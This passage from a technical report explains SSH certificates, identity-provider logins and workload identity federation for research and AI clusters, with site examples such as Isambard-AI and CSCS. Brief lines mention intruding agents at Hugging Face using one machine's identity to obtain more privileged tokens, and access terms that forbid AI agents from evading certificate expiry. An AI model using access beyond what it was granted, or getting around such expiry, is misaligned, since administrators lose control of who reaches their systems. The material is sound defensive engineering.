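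For this to work, the laptop needs the CA's public key. Moody (2019), in *ssh_config equivalent of sshd_config's TrustedUserCAKeys*, gives the line that goes into the user's file of known servers, here with a made-up domain:

```
@cert-authority *.cluster.example.org ssh-ed25519 AAAA...
```

That one line covers every login node whose name matches the pattern, including nodes added later. The pattern should be no wider than necessary, because a CA that the laptop trusts for all names could issue a valid certificate to an impostor of any server. The oinit tool writes the line when a user adds a cluster.

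Host certificates also make it easier for administrators to replace machines. GÉANT observes that a site can't reuse a host name on a new machine without changing the server's fingerprint. With static host keys, replacing a login node therefore triggers an alarming warning on every user's laptop, and users learn to dismiss these warnings. If the CA signs the new machine's key under the old name, users see no warning.

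The user still has to get the CA's key from a trusted source, such as the cluster's website. More seriously, an attacker posing as the login node can offer a plain key with no certificate. By default, the OpenSSH client then falls back to trust on first use. Setting `StrictHostKeyChecking yes` for the cluster makes the client refuse the connection instead.

### Revoking a certificate early

An administrator may need to revoke a certificate before it expires. Miller's draft defines no revocation method, but says that servers should have some way to reject individual certificates. OpenSSH uses key revocation lists, compact files that identify revoked certificates by serial number or key ID, or list the revoked keys themselves. An administrator creates a list with `ssh-keygen -k`, adds to it with `-u` and tests a certificate against it with `-Q`. The server setting `RevokedKeys` gives the path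 to this file, and the client setting `RevokedHostKeys` does the same for revoked server credentials.

Revocation lists bring back some of the copying that certificates removed, because a revoked certificate still works on any server that hasn't received the latest list. Short certificate lifetimes keep the list small, since an administrator can delete an entry once its certificate expires. They also mean that a server that misses an update accepts a stolen certificate for hours instead of years.

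A thief who controls the researcher's account at the identity provider can request another certificate as soon as the first one is revoked. The administrator therefore has to block the account there or at the CA before revoking the certificates already issued. The administrator then has to end any open sessions, because the server checks the revocation list only at login.

### What a thief can do with the CA's key

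The main objection to certificates is that they create one very valuable key, the CA's private key. Anyone who copies it can sign a certificate for any account on every server that trusts the CA, with no restrictions and no expiry date. Short certificate lifetimes offer no protection against this, as with the token-signing keys stolen from Hugging Face and OpenAI.

A cluster with static keys may already have a weak point comparable to a certificate authority (CA). If a central database supplies every user's public keys to the servers, an intruder who can change that database can add a key to any account. For such a cluster, a CA mostly replaces one critical system with another. At a small laboratory where users edit their own key files, a CA creates a new target, and whoever runs it needs the time and skill to protect it.

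Miller recommends isolating the signing key in a separate service, storing it in a hardware token or security module, or keeping it offline when it isn't needed. `ssh-keygen` can sign with a key stored in either type of hardware. As with token-signing keys, an intruder who takes over the service that uses the hardware can still request certificates, but only until someone cuts off their access.

Keeping the CA key offline works better for host certificates, which a cluster signs when it installs a machine. User certificates that last a few hours need a CA that is always available, which leaves its key more exposed. This is a good reason to use separate CAs for users and hosts. If both kinds of certificate are signed with the same key, the role field doesn't keep them separate, because a thief with the key can write either role. A cluster can also keep a third CA for administrators and have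 its management servers trust only that one. Someone who stole the researchers' CA key could then reach the researchers' accounts but could not use it to log in to the management servers.

Administrators can detect forged certificates by comparing logs. The CA should record each certificate it issues, including the serial number, key ID and public key, and send the record to a machine that an intruder on the CA can't alter. OpenSSH servers log the certificate used at each login, so an automatic comparison can find logins with certificates that the CA has no record of issuing. The comparison should include public keys as well as serial numbers, because someone who has stolen the CA's private key can reuse a real serial number, but can't log in with the public key recorded beside it without the matching private key. If an intruder misuses the signing service instead, the resulting certificates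 do appear in the CA's record, and the administrator has to look for ones that don't match a real sign-in.

Administrators should also plan how to replace the CA before they need to. The file named in `TrustedUserCAKeys` can hold several public keys. For a planned change, the administrator adds the new CA's public key to every server, starts signing with the new CA, waits for the last old certificate to expire (half a day with 12-hour certificates) and then removes the old key. If the CA's private key is stolen, the administrator has to remove the old public key from every server immediately, and every researcher then needs a new certificate before logging in again.

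Replacing a host CA takes longer, because its public key is on hundreds of laptops that the cluster doesn't manage. Until a user removes the old public key from their laptop, anyone who has stolen the matching private key can impersonate the login node to them. This makes it especially worthwhile to keep the host CA's private key offline.

### Sending a token through the login module

Gudu and colleagues also built a way to log in without certificates. When the server prompts for it, the user's program sends an OIDC access token, much as it would send a password. A module in PAM, the server's login system, passes the token to a service called motley-cue. That service checks that the token is valid, that the user meets the cluster's rules, such as membership of a research group, and that the token belongs to the requested account. It can also create the account before the first login.

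The design has several practical limits. OpenSSH accepts at most 1,023 bytes at the prompt, and some tokens are longer, so motley-cue can issue a one-time password to use in their place. Users have to install oidc-agent and a second program, mccli, which fetches the token and answers the prompt. That program supports `ssh`, `scp` and `sftp`, but not `rsync` or commands that pipe data through SSH, which researchers often use to move datasets. Users can avoid the installation by using a browser-based terminal or by copying a token by hand from the provider's website, but neither method suits scripts.

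On the server side, the administrator installs the login module and runs motley-cue where users' laptops can reach it, which adds a service that attackers can also reach. With oinit, only the CA has to be reachable from the internet. Hardt and colleagues add that some secured supercomputers may not allow the module.

An access token is a bearer token, so an intruder who controls the login node can read it as it arrives and, until it expires, try it at other services that accept it. With a certificate, the server receives only the certificate and a signature tied to that one connection. The token method also doesn't confirm the server's identity, so a fake login node could collect tokens from users who accept its fingerprint.

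Gudu and colleagues consider the token method suitable for most uses. They say that certificates fit ordinary SSH habits better but need more setup. For machine learning clusters, the token method's lack of `rsync` support and its exposure of tokens to the login node seem to outweigh its simpler setup. Physics and other research communities have used both sets of tools, but a commercial security audit was still being planned when the paper appeared in 2025.

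### OpenPubkey SSH: certificates without a separate CA

With OpenPubkey SSH (opkssh), the identity provider takes over most of the CA's role. When a user signs in, her laptop makes a key pair and includes a hash derived from the public key in the login request, in a field that the provider copies into the identity token it signs. The provider's signature therefore covers both her identity and, through the hash, her key. The provider needs no special software and receives no indication that the login is for SSH. opkssh then puts the token inside an SSH certificate, which serves only as a container, and her ordinary SSH program presents the certificate at login.

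In this design, the server is configured to run the opkssh program at each login instead of trusting a CA. The program checks the provider's signature, the hash and a list of which people may use which accounts. The administrator sets how long a token is accepted after sign-in. The server has to fetch the provider's public keys over the internet, so a login can fail if the provider is unreachable, even if the user signed in an hour earlier.

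*SSH logins in practice* (Birngruber, 2026) compares opkssh with certificates from a certificate authority (CA) for a research campus where hundreds of people use a compute cluster from laptops that the campus doesn't manage. Both give users short-lived credentials after a web sign-in, and both need a program besides the SSH client. Birngruber credits opkssh with flexible access rules and support for several existing identity providers. Unlike opkssh, CA certificates let users verify the server. They also give control over SSH features such as forwarding, but somebody has to set up the CA.

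Opkssh needs no CA, which removes one key that a thief could steal, but the identity provider's signing key remains. Someone who stole that key could forge a login for any of the provider's users whom the servers accept. A cluster with its own CA usually depends on the provider too, because the CA issues certificates to whoever the provider authenticates. Opkssh therefore reduces the number of systems that a cluster has to trust. It suits a small group that already uses a large provider such as Google and has nobody to run a CA. The group could still sign host certificates with an offline key.

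| Design | What the user needs | What the cluster needs | Verifies the server? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates from a CA, as in oinit | A program that fetches certificates; then ordinary `ssh`, `rsync` and `git` | A CA, and its public key on every server; oinit also needs motley-cue and a shared account | Yes, if the CA signs host keys and laptops have its public key |
| Token through the login module | oidc-agent and mccli, or a browser terminal | The login module on every server, and motley-cue within users' reach | No |
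| opkssh | The opkssh program; then ordinary `ssh`, `rsync` and `git` | The opkssh program and access rules on every server, with a connection to the provider | No |

### Certificate flaws that OpenSSH fixed in 2025 and 2026

OpenSSH has had few recent flaws in its handling of certificates, and the most serious ones affected a less common configuration, in which a user trusts a CA for her own account instead of relying on the server-wide `TrustedUserCAKeys` setting. She adds the CA to her `authorized_keys` file, where she can also list the principals she accepts. Version 10.3, released in April (OpenSSH, 2026), fixed two problems with these lists.

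The first flaw was that the server treated a comma inside a principal as a separator, as explained in *SplitSSHell* by Cyera, the security company that found it. A certificate for a single principal called `deploy,root` could then count as a certificate for `root`. The bug affected OpenSSH versions 5.6 to 10.2. To exploit it, an attacker needed a trusted CA that would sign a name containing a comma, and OpenSSH notes that typical CAs tightly restrict the names they sign. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-35414* describes the risk to Red Hat products as limited, partly because certificates are off by default.

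Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-35414* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 4.2 out of 10. Ubuntu also added the fix to older packages, so a server running its patched OpenSSH 9.6 is safe from this bug even though the version number is below 10.3. Administrators should therefore check the full package version.

The second problem was that, under the same kind of entry, a certificate with no principals let its holder log in as any user who trusted the CA. OpenSSH had designed it that way, but later decided that the risk of a CA issuing such a certificate by mistake was too great. An empty list of principals now matches nobody. Myers (2026), in *cert-authority handling in authorized_keys broken*, had deliberately used certificates without principals on his own machines for years, and found in August that a newer server rejected them. Administrators should check for such certificates before upgrading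 a cluster, or some users may be locked out.

The release notes for OpenSSH 10.4 in July and 10.5 in August list no certificate flaws, but OpenSSH 10.6, from October 2026, fixed two. `ssh-keygen` had mishandled daylight saving time when converting dates, which could shift a certificate's expiry by up to an hour in most time zones. An hour hardly matters for a certificate that lasts a year, but a one-hour certificate might expire immediately or last two hours. The other flaw affected `AuthorizedPrincipalsFile`, a setting that administrators can turn off with the value "none". In rules for particular users or addresses, the server looked for a file named "none" instead.

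Since OpenSSH 10.1, released in October 2025, the program that loads certificates into the SSH agent has the agent delete them five minutes after they expire (OpenSSH, 2025). Servers also log enough detail to identify a certificate they refuse, which helps administrators explain to researchers why a login failed.

*OpenSSH 10.6p2 released* (Hansteen, 2026) reproduces the November announcement of a critical flaw, unrelated to certificates, that let attackers bypass password login on some Linux systems, such as Alpine Linux. The immediate remedy was to turn off password login, which a cluster that relies on certificates can do without locking out its users. The announcement also reports that AI agents have rediscovered bugs within hours, so OpenSSH now releases fixes more often. Administrators will need to install them promptly, on the CA's machine as well as on the login nodes.

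## How do research and AI supercomputers use SSH certificates?

Several research supercomputers now require an SSH certificate to log in, and most of these certificates last 12 to 24 hours. Isambard-AI, a British machine for AI research, is the best one to study in detail because its design and user guide are public. Sites differ most in how they treat scripts that log in unattended. Some make no exception for them, while others allow them a longer-lived credential.

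### Signing in to Isambard-AI

The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS) runs Isambard-AI, which has 5,448 NVIDIA GPUs and serves researchers across the UK. Many of its users come from browser-based AI services and are new to supercomputers. McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods (*Isambard-AI*, 2024) therefore planned a web sign-in like those services have, with SSH certificates for people who want a terminal.

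Alam, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC*, describe what the team built. A researcher can't simply register. The leader of a project has to invite her through a web portal, and she then creates her account by signing in through her university. After that, she logs in from her laptop as follows:

1. She runs Clifton, a small program from BriCS, which finds her SSH public key.
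2. Clifton sends her to a web page run by an identity broker, a service that connects the supercomputer to outside identity providers. The broker passes her to MyAccessID, GÉANT's shared sign-in service, and from there she reaches her own university's login page.
3. The project portal confirms that she still has access and gives the broker a list of her accounts, one for each active project.
4. The CA signs her public key and writes those accounts into the certificate.
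5. Clifton saves the certificate. It can also add a short name for each project to her SSH settings, so that she only has to type `ssh` and that name.

According to BriCS's *Log in (SSH and Clifton)* as of July 2026, the certificate lasts 12 hours, so users run Clifton again each day they use the machine. They can scan a QR code to sign in on a phone instead of using the laptop's browser.

The portal check in step 3 ties each new certificate to current membership of a project. If a project leader removes a researcher at noon, the CA will not sign another certificate for her on that project, but one from that morning could still work until the evening unless staff also close her account or block her. Researchers who leave a university can no longer sign in through it once it closes their account. Companies and government bodies such as the UK's AI Safety Institute were outside MyAccessID,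 so their staff use a separate identity provider that the Isambard team manages, and the team has to close those accounts itself.

A researcher with two projects has two Unix accounts, each named after her and the project, so a job she runs for one project doesn't automatically have her access to the other project's files. This separation gives less protection if someone steals her private key and certificate, because the certificate covers all her projects.

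### The jump host and the emergency cut-off

The login nodes aren't reachable from the internet, so every SSH connection first goes through a jump host, which only relays connections. Alam and colleagues run the jump host as a group of identical virtual machines with read-only system images and only the software they need. Staff can update one machine while the others carry the traffic, which helps when OpenSSH publishes an urgent fix.

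Clifton writes SSH settings that make the jump host invisible to the user. Her laptop tunnels through it and signs in directly to the login node, so an intruder on the jump host can't read her session or use her key.

Because all SSH traffic passes through the jump host, it is also a good place to block access. People outside the Isambard team can operate an emergency cut-off that immediately ends a flagged user's connection and blocks new ones. In an extreme case, they can shut down the whole jump host service. Certificates alone can't end an open connection, because the server checks them only at login. Blocking one user is less disruptive than taking a cluster offline, as Bath did in 2020, but staff first have to know which accounts the intruder is using. They would also have to cancel the user's running jobs, which don't depend on the SSH connection.

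BriCS also has rules that protect the 12-hour limit. Users may not leave terminal sessions running on a login node after they disconnect, and the access terms forbid any attempt to get around the expiry, including attempts by AI agents. An idle shell closes after 24 hours.

### Separate access for administrators

Alam and colleagues planned for about 20 administrators, who have separate accounts with a different identity provider and sign in with a hardware token. Signing in gives an administrator a temporary credential for joining a private Tailscale network. The administrator then connects through another jump host to the management machines, where each service has its own permissions. No account has root access everywhere. A certificate stolen from a researcher does not work on this route, and the management network has its own emergency cut-off.

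The CA also runs separately from the supercomputer, in a public cloud with the identity broker and the portal. An intruder who gained root on a login node, as at least one did in 2020, would not find the CA's private key there.

### What it took to build

The work that Alam and colleagues describe took the team less than six months. The first part of Isambard-AI arrived at the end of March 2024 and was in use by that autumn. The team was small but had few older systems to look after, which the authors call a great advantage. A centre with thousands of existing users would also have to move them off their static keys, so the change would probably take longer.

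In September 2024 the team tested the sign-in at a conference workshop, where 45 trainees logged in and ran Jupyter notebooks at the same time. Because they worked in the browser, the workshop tested the identity broker and the portal but not Clifton, the CA or the SSH jump host. Most trainees liked the resemblance to a cloud service, except those who knew only traditional clusters, who are also the people most likely to want SSH.

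The authors admit several shortcomings. The division into separate networks can confuse people and will be harder to manage as services and users are added. Few supercomputing centres use tools such as Tailscale, so more development may be needed to fit them into administrators' routines. MyAccessID covers mainly research institutions, and the separate provider for everyone else doesn't connect to other organisations' logins. The sign-in system encrypts its traffic, but encryption is not yet common on the fast internal network and shared file systems of supercomputers, and certificates don't add it.

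Other centres can reuse the software. StackHPC, a consultancy that helped with the Bristol design, has used Clifton and Conch, Bristol's CA program, to give outside researchers access to Slurm clusters. It describes the tools as being at an early stage. StackHPC's main difficulty is that each service expects user information in a different form, so somebody has to set up the translation. Its setup guide puts the CA's private key in a Kubernetes Secret, so anyone who follows the guide should at least turn on encryption for Secrets.

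### How other centres issue certificates

By 2019, NERSC, the US Department of Energy's computing centre in Berkeley, was already issuing SSH certificates with a default lifetime of 24 hours through a service called sshproxy (NERSC, 2019). NERSC's *Multi-Factor Authentication (MFA)* still gives that figure in September 2026. To get a certificate, a user types her password and a one-time code into the sshproxy program or signs in through her home institution in a browser. She can instead type the password and code at every SSH login, so the certificate is partly a convenience.

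The Swiss national centre, CSCS, does not allow passwords for SSH. As of July 2026, CSCS's *Using SSH* tells users to have their key signed with the `cscs-key` program or on a web page, after signing in with a second factor. The certificate lasts one day unless the user asks for one minute. Users can create at most five certificates a day and can revoke their own, with immediate effect on all the centre's systems. This helps if a laptop goes missing at a weekend, but only once the user notices the loss.

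Italy's CINECA, whose machines include Leonardo, issues 12-hour certificates through Smallstep's open-source program `step`. Users sign in through a browser with a password and a one-time code, according to CINECA's *Access to the Systems* (June 2026). ASC, the Austrian research computing centre, uses the same program, and its certificates last a working day. In Finland, CSC's *Setting up SSH keys* (October 2026) says that the Roihu supercomputer requires 24-hour certificates, which users get from a web portal or with a Python script.

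Most of these centres ask users to install another program, but WAYF's *SSH access for web-based federated logins* describes software that doesn't require this. WAYF, Denmark's sign-in federation for research and education, built the software with the national computing organisation DeiC. The researcher signs in on a web page, which shows her an SSH command. She pastes it into a terminal, and her ordinary SSH program connects to the CA and downloads a certificate for her key.

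EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing partnership, chose the Danish software for a shared access platform. WAYF says this version signs certificates with keys in a hardware security module and that an outside company gave the software a favourable security review. The platform opened on 15 April 2026, at first only for new projects and allocations, according to EuroHPC JU's *First release of the EuroHPC Federation Platform* (2026). GÉANT says users can reach the connected supercomputers directly by SSH with short-lived certificates. A researcher with time on machines in several countries could use one sign-in for all of them.

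As of November 2026, certificates from Cambridge's mathematics department last one month, according to University of Cambridge's *SSH certificates at Maths*. The department plans to reduce this gradually to no more than a week, which it calls current best practice. A month is too long to count as short-lived, and even a week is seven times the lifetime at CSCS. The department may be cautious partly because daily renewal would be tedious. Unless they are on a computer that the department manages, users of its Swirles cluster upload their public key to a departmental server, request the certificate there, sign in through the university and copy the certificate back.

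### Scripts that log in by themselves

A nightly script that copies results to a laboratory's own server can't answer a browser prompt, so once the researcher's certificate expires, the script can't open a new connection until she signs in again. A long copy that she starts just before the certificate expires can still finish, because its connection stays open. BriCS's *File Transfer* (November 2026) says that staff don't move data for users and make no exceptions.

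CSCS's *Service Accounts* (April 2026) describes separate accounts for automation, each with an API key that a script stores. The script exchanges this key for a temporary token, then exchanges the token for an SSH certificate that lasts one minute. A session opened within that minute can continue after the certificate expires, but each new `ssh` command needs a new certificate. CSCS supplies a short shell function that fetches one every time.

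This arrangement still depends on a stored API key, and anyone who copies that key can request certificates for as long as it works. But it improves on a researcher's static SSH key. The API key belongs to the service account, so the project can replace it without locking anyone out, and the script never sends it to the login node. Someone who copies only the SSH key and certificate has at most a minute to use them.

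NERSC instead lets users request longer-lived keys by explaining their workflow, which staff review before approving the request. The review lets NERSC refuse people who merely find daily sign-ins tiresome, but it takes staff time, and anyone who steals an approved key can use it for longer.

CINECA has dedicated transfer machines that accept only a few commands, such as `rsync` and `scp`. CINECA's *Pitagora datamovers in production* (March 2026) says that users connecting from outside need a certificate. Users already on a CINECA cluster don't, because the transfer machine accepts the cluster's identification of them. This method, called host-based authentication, lets a script on the cluster send data to the transfer machine at any hour without a stored key.

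### Expiring access without certificates

Some clusters don't issue certificates but still limit how long a user can log in with an SSH key. At bwHPC, which serves universities in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, a user registers an ordinary SSH key and unlocks it with a password and a one-time code. The key then works for 8 or 12 hours, depending on the cluster. NHR@KIT, in Karlsruhe, allows one hour after the last two-factor login and ignores `authorized_keys` files that users create themselves.

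Users don't need a program to fetch certificates under this system. But a thief who copied a user's private key a year ago can log in whenever the user has unlocked that key, without stealing anything else. Two of the bwHPC clusters accept hardware keys for 720 days without a further unlock. Keeping the private key inside a physical device that the user has to touch at each login reduces the risk of this long period.

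NVIDIA instead uses Kerberos for Eos, its own AI supercomputer, which ranked ninth in the world in November 2023. Kerberos is an older system in which a central server gives a user a time-limited ticket that other services accept. Calmels (2025) described the setup in *Comprehensive Federated Authentication for AI/HPC Infrastructure*, a talk at the open-source software conference FOSDEM. A sample ticket in his slides lasts ten hours and is renewable for a week.

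An employee can log in with a company password plus an SSH key, with the Kerberos ticket already on a Windows laptop, or through a cloud sign-in with a second factor. The first method still uses a static SSH key, but a thief who has only the key can't get in. Calmels gave two main reasons for choosing Kerberos. NVIDIA wanted one system for SSH, storage and its other cluster services, whereas an SSH certificate covers only the SSH login. NVIDIA also wanted employees to use plain SSH, so it wouldn't have to maintain and patch a program on their laptops.

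NVIDIA did have to write a service, called Sybil, to handle tickets for jobs. When a user submits a job, Sybil stores her ticket, renews it while the job waits and passes it to the compute nodes. For automated software tests, Sybil can create a ticket in a user's name without her being present, which makes its server as sensitive as a CA. An audience member who had reviewed the code objected that standard Kerberos features could do this without creating a full ticket. Calmels replied that NVIDIA can't know in advance which services a user's job will need. A narrower ticket would give a thief access to fewer services, but somebody would have to list the services a job needs before it runs.

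The table gives the position at each site on the date shown. Eos is included for comparison, although it issues tickets.

| Site and date | Lifetime | Sign-in | Program on the laptop | Unattended transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, UK (July 2026; transfers, November 2026) | 12 hours | University account, in a browser or on a phone | Clifton | No special arrangement |
| CSCS, Switzerland (July 2026; service accounts, April 2026) | 1 day or 1 minute | CSCS account with a second factor | `cscs-key`, or a web page | Stored API key obtains one-minute certificates |
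| NERSC, US (September 2026) | 24 hours by default | Password and one-time code, or home institution's login | `sshproxy` | Longer-lived key after a review |
| CINECA, Italy (June 2026; transfers, March 2026) | 12 hours | Password and one-time code, in a browser | `step` | No certificate needed from inside its clusters |
| Roihu, Finland (October 2026) | 24 hours | CSC or institutional account | Python script, or a web page | Certificate needed for every new connection |
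| EuroHPC platform (April 2026) | Short; no figure given | Home institution's login through MyAccessID | Ordinary SSH program | No arrangement described |
| Cambridge mathematics, UK (November 2026) | 1 month, to fall to at most a week | University account | `step`, often run on a departmental server | A script can use the same certificate for a month |
| Eos, NVIDIA (February 2025) | 10 hours in the example, renewable for a week | Company password and SSH key, Windows login, or cloud sign-in | Ordinary SSH program | Sybil renews tickets for jobs |

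### Weak points in these setups

Several sites do not get all the protection certificates can offer. Clifton signs a key that the user already has, and CSCS tells users to generate their key only once. Someone who stole that private key months ago therefore needs only the latest certificate, which is usually stored in the same folder. NERSC's service, like oinit, creates a new key pair each time, but NERSC's service sends the private key to the user over the network. CSCS still offers a similar option but is phasing it out, because a private key should stay on the machine that generated it.

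Agent forwarding, which lets an intruder on the login node sign as the connected user, is common too. NERSC includes it in its recommended SSH settings, and CINECA tells users of some popular Windows programs to allow it. NERSC also uses host-based authentication between its machines, so an intruder who gets into one with a stolen certificate can move to others without signing in again.

Many sites use certificates for users but not for servers. BriCS publishes the fingerprints of its login nodes and leaves users to compare them. At CINECA, one address leads to several login nodes with different keys, so users can see a warning that the server's identity has changed. CINECA provides a script that deletes the saved keys and stores whatever keys the servers present when it runs. If an attacker were answering in their place, the script would save the attacker's key. Cambridge and ASC sign their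 servers' keys instead.

### Have certificates reduced break-ins?

These accounts don't show whether certificates reduce break-ins. They were written by the people who built or run the systems, and none compares break-ins before and after the change, or with those at a similar site without certificates. Isambard-AI has used certificates since it opened, so it has no earlier period to compare. According to Martinasso in *Rethinking Interactive HPC Resource Access*, the outline for a 2025 conference session, CSCS introduced signed keys to require a second factor. If break-ins fell there, either measure could be the reason.

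Serious intrusions are also rare at any one site. A centre that suffers one every ten years on average would have about a 60% chance of going five years without one, even if it changed nothing. NERSC had certificates before the European attacks of May 2020, and reports of those attacks don't name it, but that is little evidence that certificates protected it, since the intruders may never have tried to get in.

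The accounts are better evidence that certificates work in daily use. NERSC has issued them for more than seven years, and several national centres now rely on them. The accounts also give some idea of the effort involved. Bristol needed a dedicated team for about half a year, and centres with their own client programs have to maintain versions for Windows, macOS and Linux. CINECA uses an existing client, but its users need another program to use it with PuTTY and similar Windows software, and at least one SSH program doesn't work with it at all.

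There is less evidence about users. In *What Deploying MFA Taught Us About Changing Infrastructure*, NERSC's staff called their introduction of two-factor login a success and said that the harder problems were "largely social rather than technical". Six years later, Martinasso, Alam from Bristol and their fellow organisers were still asking how centres could measure whether users accept temporary access.

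CSC in Finland requires certificates on Roihu but still accepts registered keys without them on its other supercomputers, which may allow a partial comparison of break-ins. The systems' users and software also differ, so certificates might not explain any difference. Login records could provide more direct evidence. Expiry has probably stopped a thief if a server refuses an expired certificate from an address the certificate's owner has never used, and the owner confirms that they weren't travelling.

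## How can a training job reach cloud storage without a stored key?

A researcher can sign in to get an SSH certificate, but her training job may start when she isn't there, so it needs another way to prove its identity. With workload identity federation, the platform that starts the job issues a signed token that identifies the job to the cloud provider, so nobody has to create a cloud key, copy it to the cluster or remember to delete it.

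The arrangement is easier to set up on Kubernetes, which already gives each job an identity, than on Slurm. Its weak point is the rule that determines which tokens the cloud accepts. If the rule is too broad, it can let in every job on the cluster.

### The exchange, step by step

An administrator first registers the cluster with the cloud as an issuer of tokens and writes a trust rule. From then on, the exchange runs by itself:

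1. Kubernetes starts the job and puts a signed token in a file that the job can read.
2. The cloud's software library, which the training script already uses to save checkpoints, sends this token to the cloud's token service.
3. The token service looks up the cluster's public key and checks the signature. It also checks that the token hasn't expired and that its issuer, audience and subject match the rule.
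4. If everything matches, the service returns a temporary credential, which typically lasts an hour.
5. The library uses this credential for its requests to storage and repeats the exchange before it expires.

The cloud needs only the cluster's public key. As Allam points out, the two sides never share a secret, so a thief can't steal one from the cloud and use it to pose as a job.

Researchers usually don't have to change their code. OKD, an open-source Kubernetes distribution, puts a settings file in each job and points Google's usual environment variable at it. This file replaces a downloaded service account key. It lists only where to find the token, where to send it and which Google account to request, so someone who copied the file couldn't log in with it.

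### One token and one rule

Suppose a research group trains models in a Kubernetes namespace called `vision-lab`. A namespace is a named part of a cluster with its own permissions. The group's training jobs run under a Kubernetes service account called `trainer` and save checkpoints to a Google bucket called `vision-checkpoints`. The main contents of a job's token might be:

```
{
  "iss": "https://oidc.cluster.example.org",
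  "sub": "system:serviceaccount:vision-lab:trainer",
  "aud": "sts.googleapis.com",
  "iat": 1796119200,
  "exp": 1796122800
}
```

Each line is a claim, a statement about the token or the job. The last two give the times of issue and expiry in seconds since 1970, and here they are 10:00 and 11:00 UTC on 1 December 2026. The token service makes five checks:

| Check | What the service requires | What the check keeps out |
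|---|---|---|
| Signature | Made with the cluster's signing key | Forged or altered tokens |
| Issuer (`iss`) | `https://oidc.cluster.example.org` | Tokens from other clusters |
| Audience (`aud`) | `sts.googleapis.com` | Tokens meant for another service, which that service could otherwise reuse |
| Expiry (`exp`) | A time in the future | Old copies |
| Subject (`sub`) | `system:serviceaccount:vision-lab:trainer` | Other jobs on the same cluster |

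On Google's own Kubernetes service, Google handles the first four checks. The administrator supplies the subject by naming the job's account in a permission on the bucket, here with made-up project details:

```
gcloud storage buckets add-iam-policy-binding gs://vision-checkpoints \
  --role=roles/storage.objectUser \
  --member=principal://iam.googleapis.com/projects/123456789012/locations/global/workloadIdentityPools/vision-project.svc.id.goog/subject/ns/vision-lab/sa/trainer \
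  --condition=None
```

The role determines what the job can do in the bucket. The example in Google Cloud's guide grants only read access, so a job couldn't save anything. The role above lets the job read, write and delete files, so it can resume from a checkpoint and delete old ones. A role that only allows adding new files would protect existing checkpoints from a thief or a faulty script, but the group would need another way to delete them.

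The permission applies to a service account rather than a person or a single job, so anyone who can start jobs in `vision-lab` can normally run them as `trainer` and write to the bucket. If a job's author doesn't choose a service account, Kubernetes assigns the namespace's default one, so an administrator should avoid giving that account any access. Google's identifier for the service account includes the project and namespace but not the cluster, so if the same project has a test cluster with its own `vision-lab` namespace and `trainer` account, jobs there can write to the bucket too.

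If the rule omitted the subject, the token service would also accept a token from a student's job in a namespace called `coursework`, because that token has the same issuer and audience and a valid signature. The student's job could then overwrite or delete the group's checkpoints. The group might not notice the mistake, because its own jobs would still work.

The same omission is worse when many organisations share an issuer. GitHub signs tokens for automated jobs in every code repository it hosts, all with the same issuer. Allam warns that a rule that doesn't specify a subject would accept a token from any repository on GitHub, including one an attacker created five minutes earlier.

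### Other mistakes in trust rules

Wildcards can make a rule broader than its author intended. A rule for `system:serviceaccount:vision-lab:train*` accepts `trainer`, but it would also accept a `training-demo` account that somebody adds later. On GitHub, `repo:my-org/*` covers one organisation's repositories, but `repo:my-org*` would also cover those of `my-org-tools`, a name that a stranger could register.

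Someone else can also take over a name. PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, accepts uploads from GitHub jobs through federation. If a developer deletes her GitHub account, an attacker might register the same name, recreate the repository and obtain tokens that look like hers. PyPI's *Internals and Technical Details* calls this an account resurrection attack. PyPI prevents it by also checking the account's ID number, which stays with the original account. A similar problem occurs in a cluster when one group's namespace is deleted and another group creates one with the same name, so administrators should delete the cloud permissions along with the namespace.

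A precise rule doesn't help if the wrong person controls the program it covers. PyPI warns that a weakness in an approved workflow can be as bad as a stolen credential. On a cluster, anyone who can change the training script or the software image that runs as `trainer` can use `trainer`'s access to the bucket.

The intrusion into Hugging Face is a documented case of overly broad rules about who could request tokens, rather than about how a cloud checked them. The cluster's rules let the intruding agents use one machine's identity to obtain tokens for more privileged services.

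Long-lived tokens that administrators created earlier for Kubernetes service accounts can also undermine a new system. Google Cloud notes that if a Kubernetes service account is linked to a Google service account, someone can exchange such a token for Google access tokens. A forgotten Kubernetes token is then about as useful to a thief as a static cloud key.

Some services reject the riskiest rules. According to Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, a rule for its Claude API must include a condition on the subject or other claims, not just the audience. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* allows a wildcard only at the end of a value, after other text. One of its examples accepts any subject from a repository but separately requires the main branch, so a token from an experimental branch fails. Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers* allows no wildcards.

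Administrators can find many of the remaining mistakes by running the training script in a neighbouring namespace and confirming that the token service denies it access. This catches a rule with no subject, which checking only that the right job gets access would miss. Anthropic suggests registering production and test clusters as separate issuers, so that a loose rule for one doesn't apply to the other. OpenAI recommends removing unused rules and watching for unexpected access patterns.

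### Google, AWS, Azure and SPIFFE

The three large clouds use much the same exchange but keep the rule in different places. Google lets the administrator name the job directly in a permission on the bucket. Some Google services don't fully support this, so for those the job must also act as a Google service account.

On AWS, the rule belongs to a role, a set of permissions that a program can take on temporarily. The administrator has to correctly specify which jobs can take on the role and which buckets the role can reach. On Azure, the administrator links the job's outside identity to one in Entra, Microsoft's identity service, and gives the Entra identity access to storage.

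Each cloud can also issue tokens for use elsewhere. OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for AWS* describes a setup that accepts tokens from Amazon's Kubernetes service and tokens that other Amazon programs request directly. OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for Microsoft Azure* describes the Azure equivalents, including managed identities, which are accounts that Azure attaches to a machine or service. A job in one company's cloud can therefore use another company's service without a stored key for either.

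SPIFFE is an open, cloud-independent standard for workload identities. It gives each workload a name, such as `spiffe://cluster.example.org/vision/trainer`, and a signed document containing that name. SPIRE, a widely used program that implements the standard, issues these documents. The document replaces the first token in the exchange, but the cloud still has to accept it and still controls access to the bucket.

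| System | What identifies the job | Where the administrator writes the rule | Default lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Token from Kubernetes or another issuer | On the bucket, or on a Google service account | 1 hour |
| AWS | Token from Kubernetes or another issuer | On a role | 1 hour |
| Azure | Managed identity, or token from Kubernetes | On an identity in Microsoft Entra | Set by Microsoft Entra |
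| SPIFFE, using SPIRE | Facts about the machine and the process | On the SPIRE server | 1 hour for a certificate, 5 minutes for a token |

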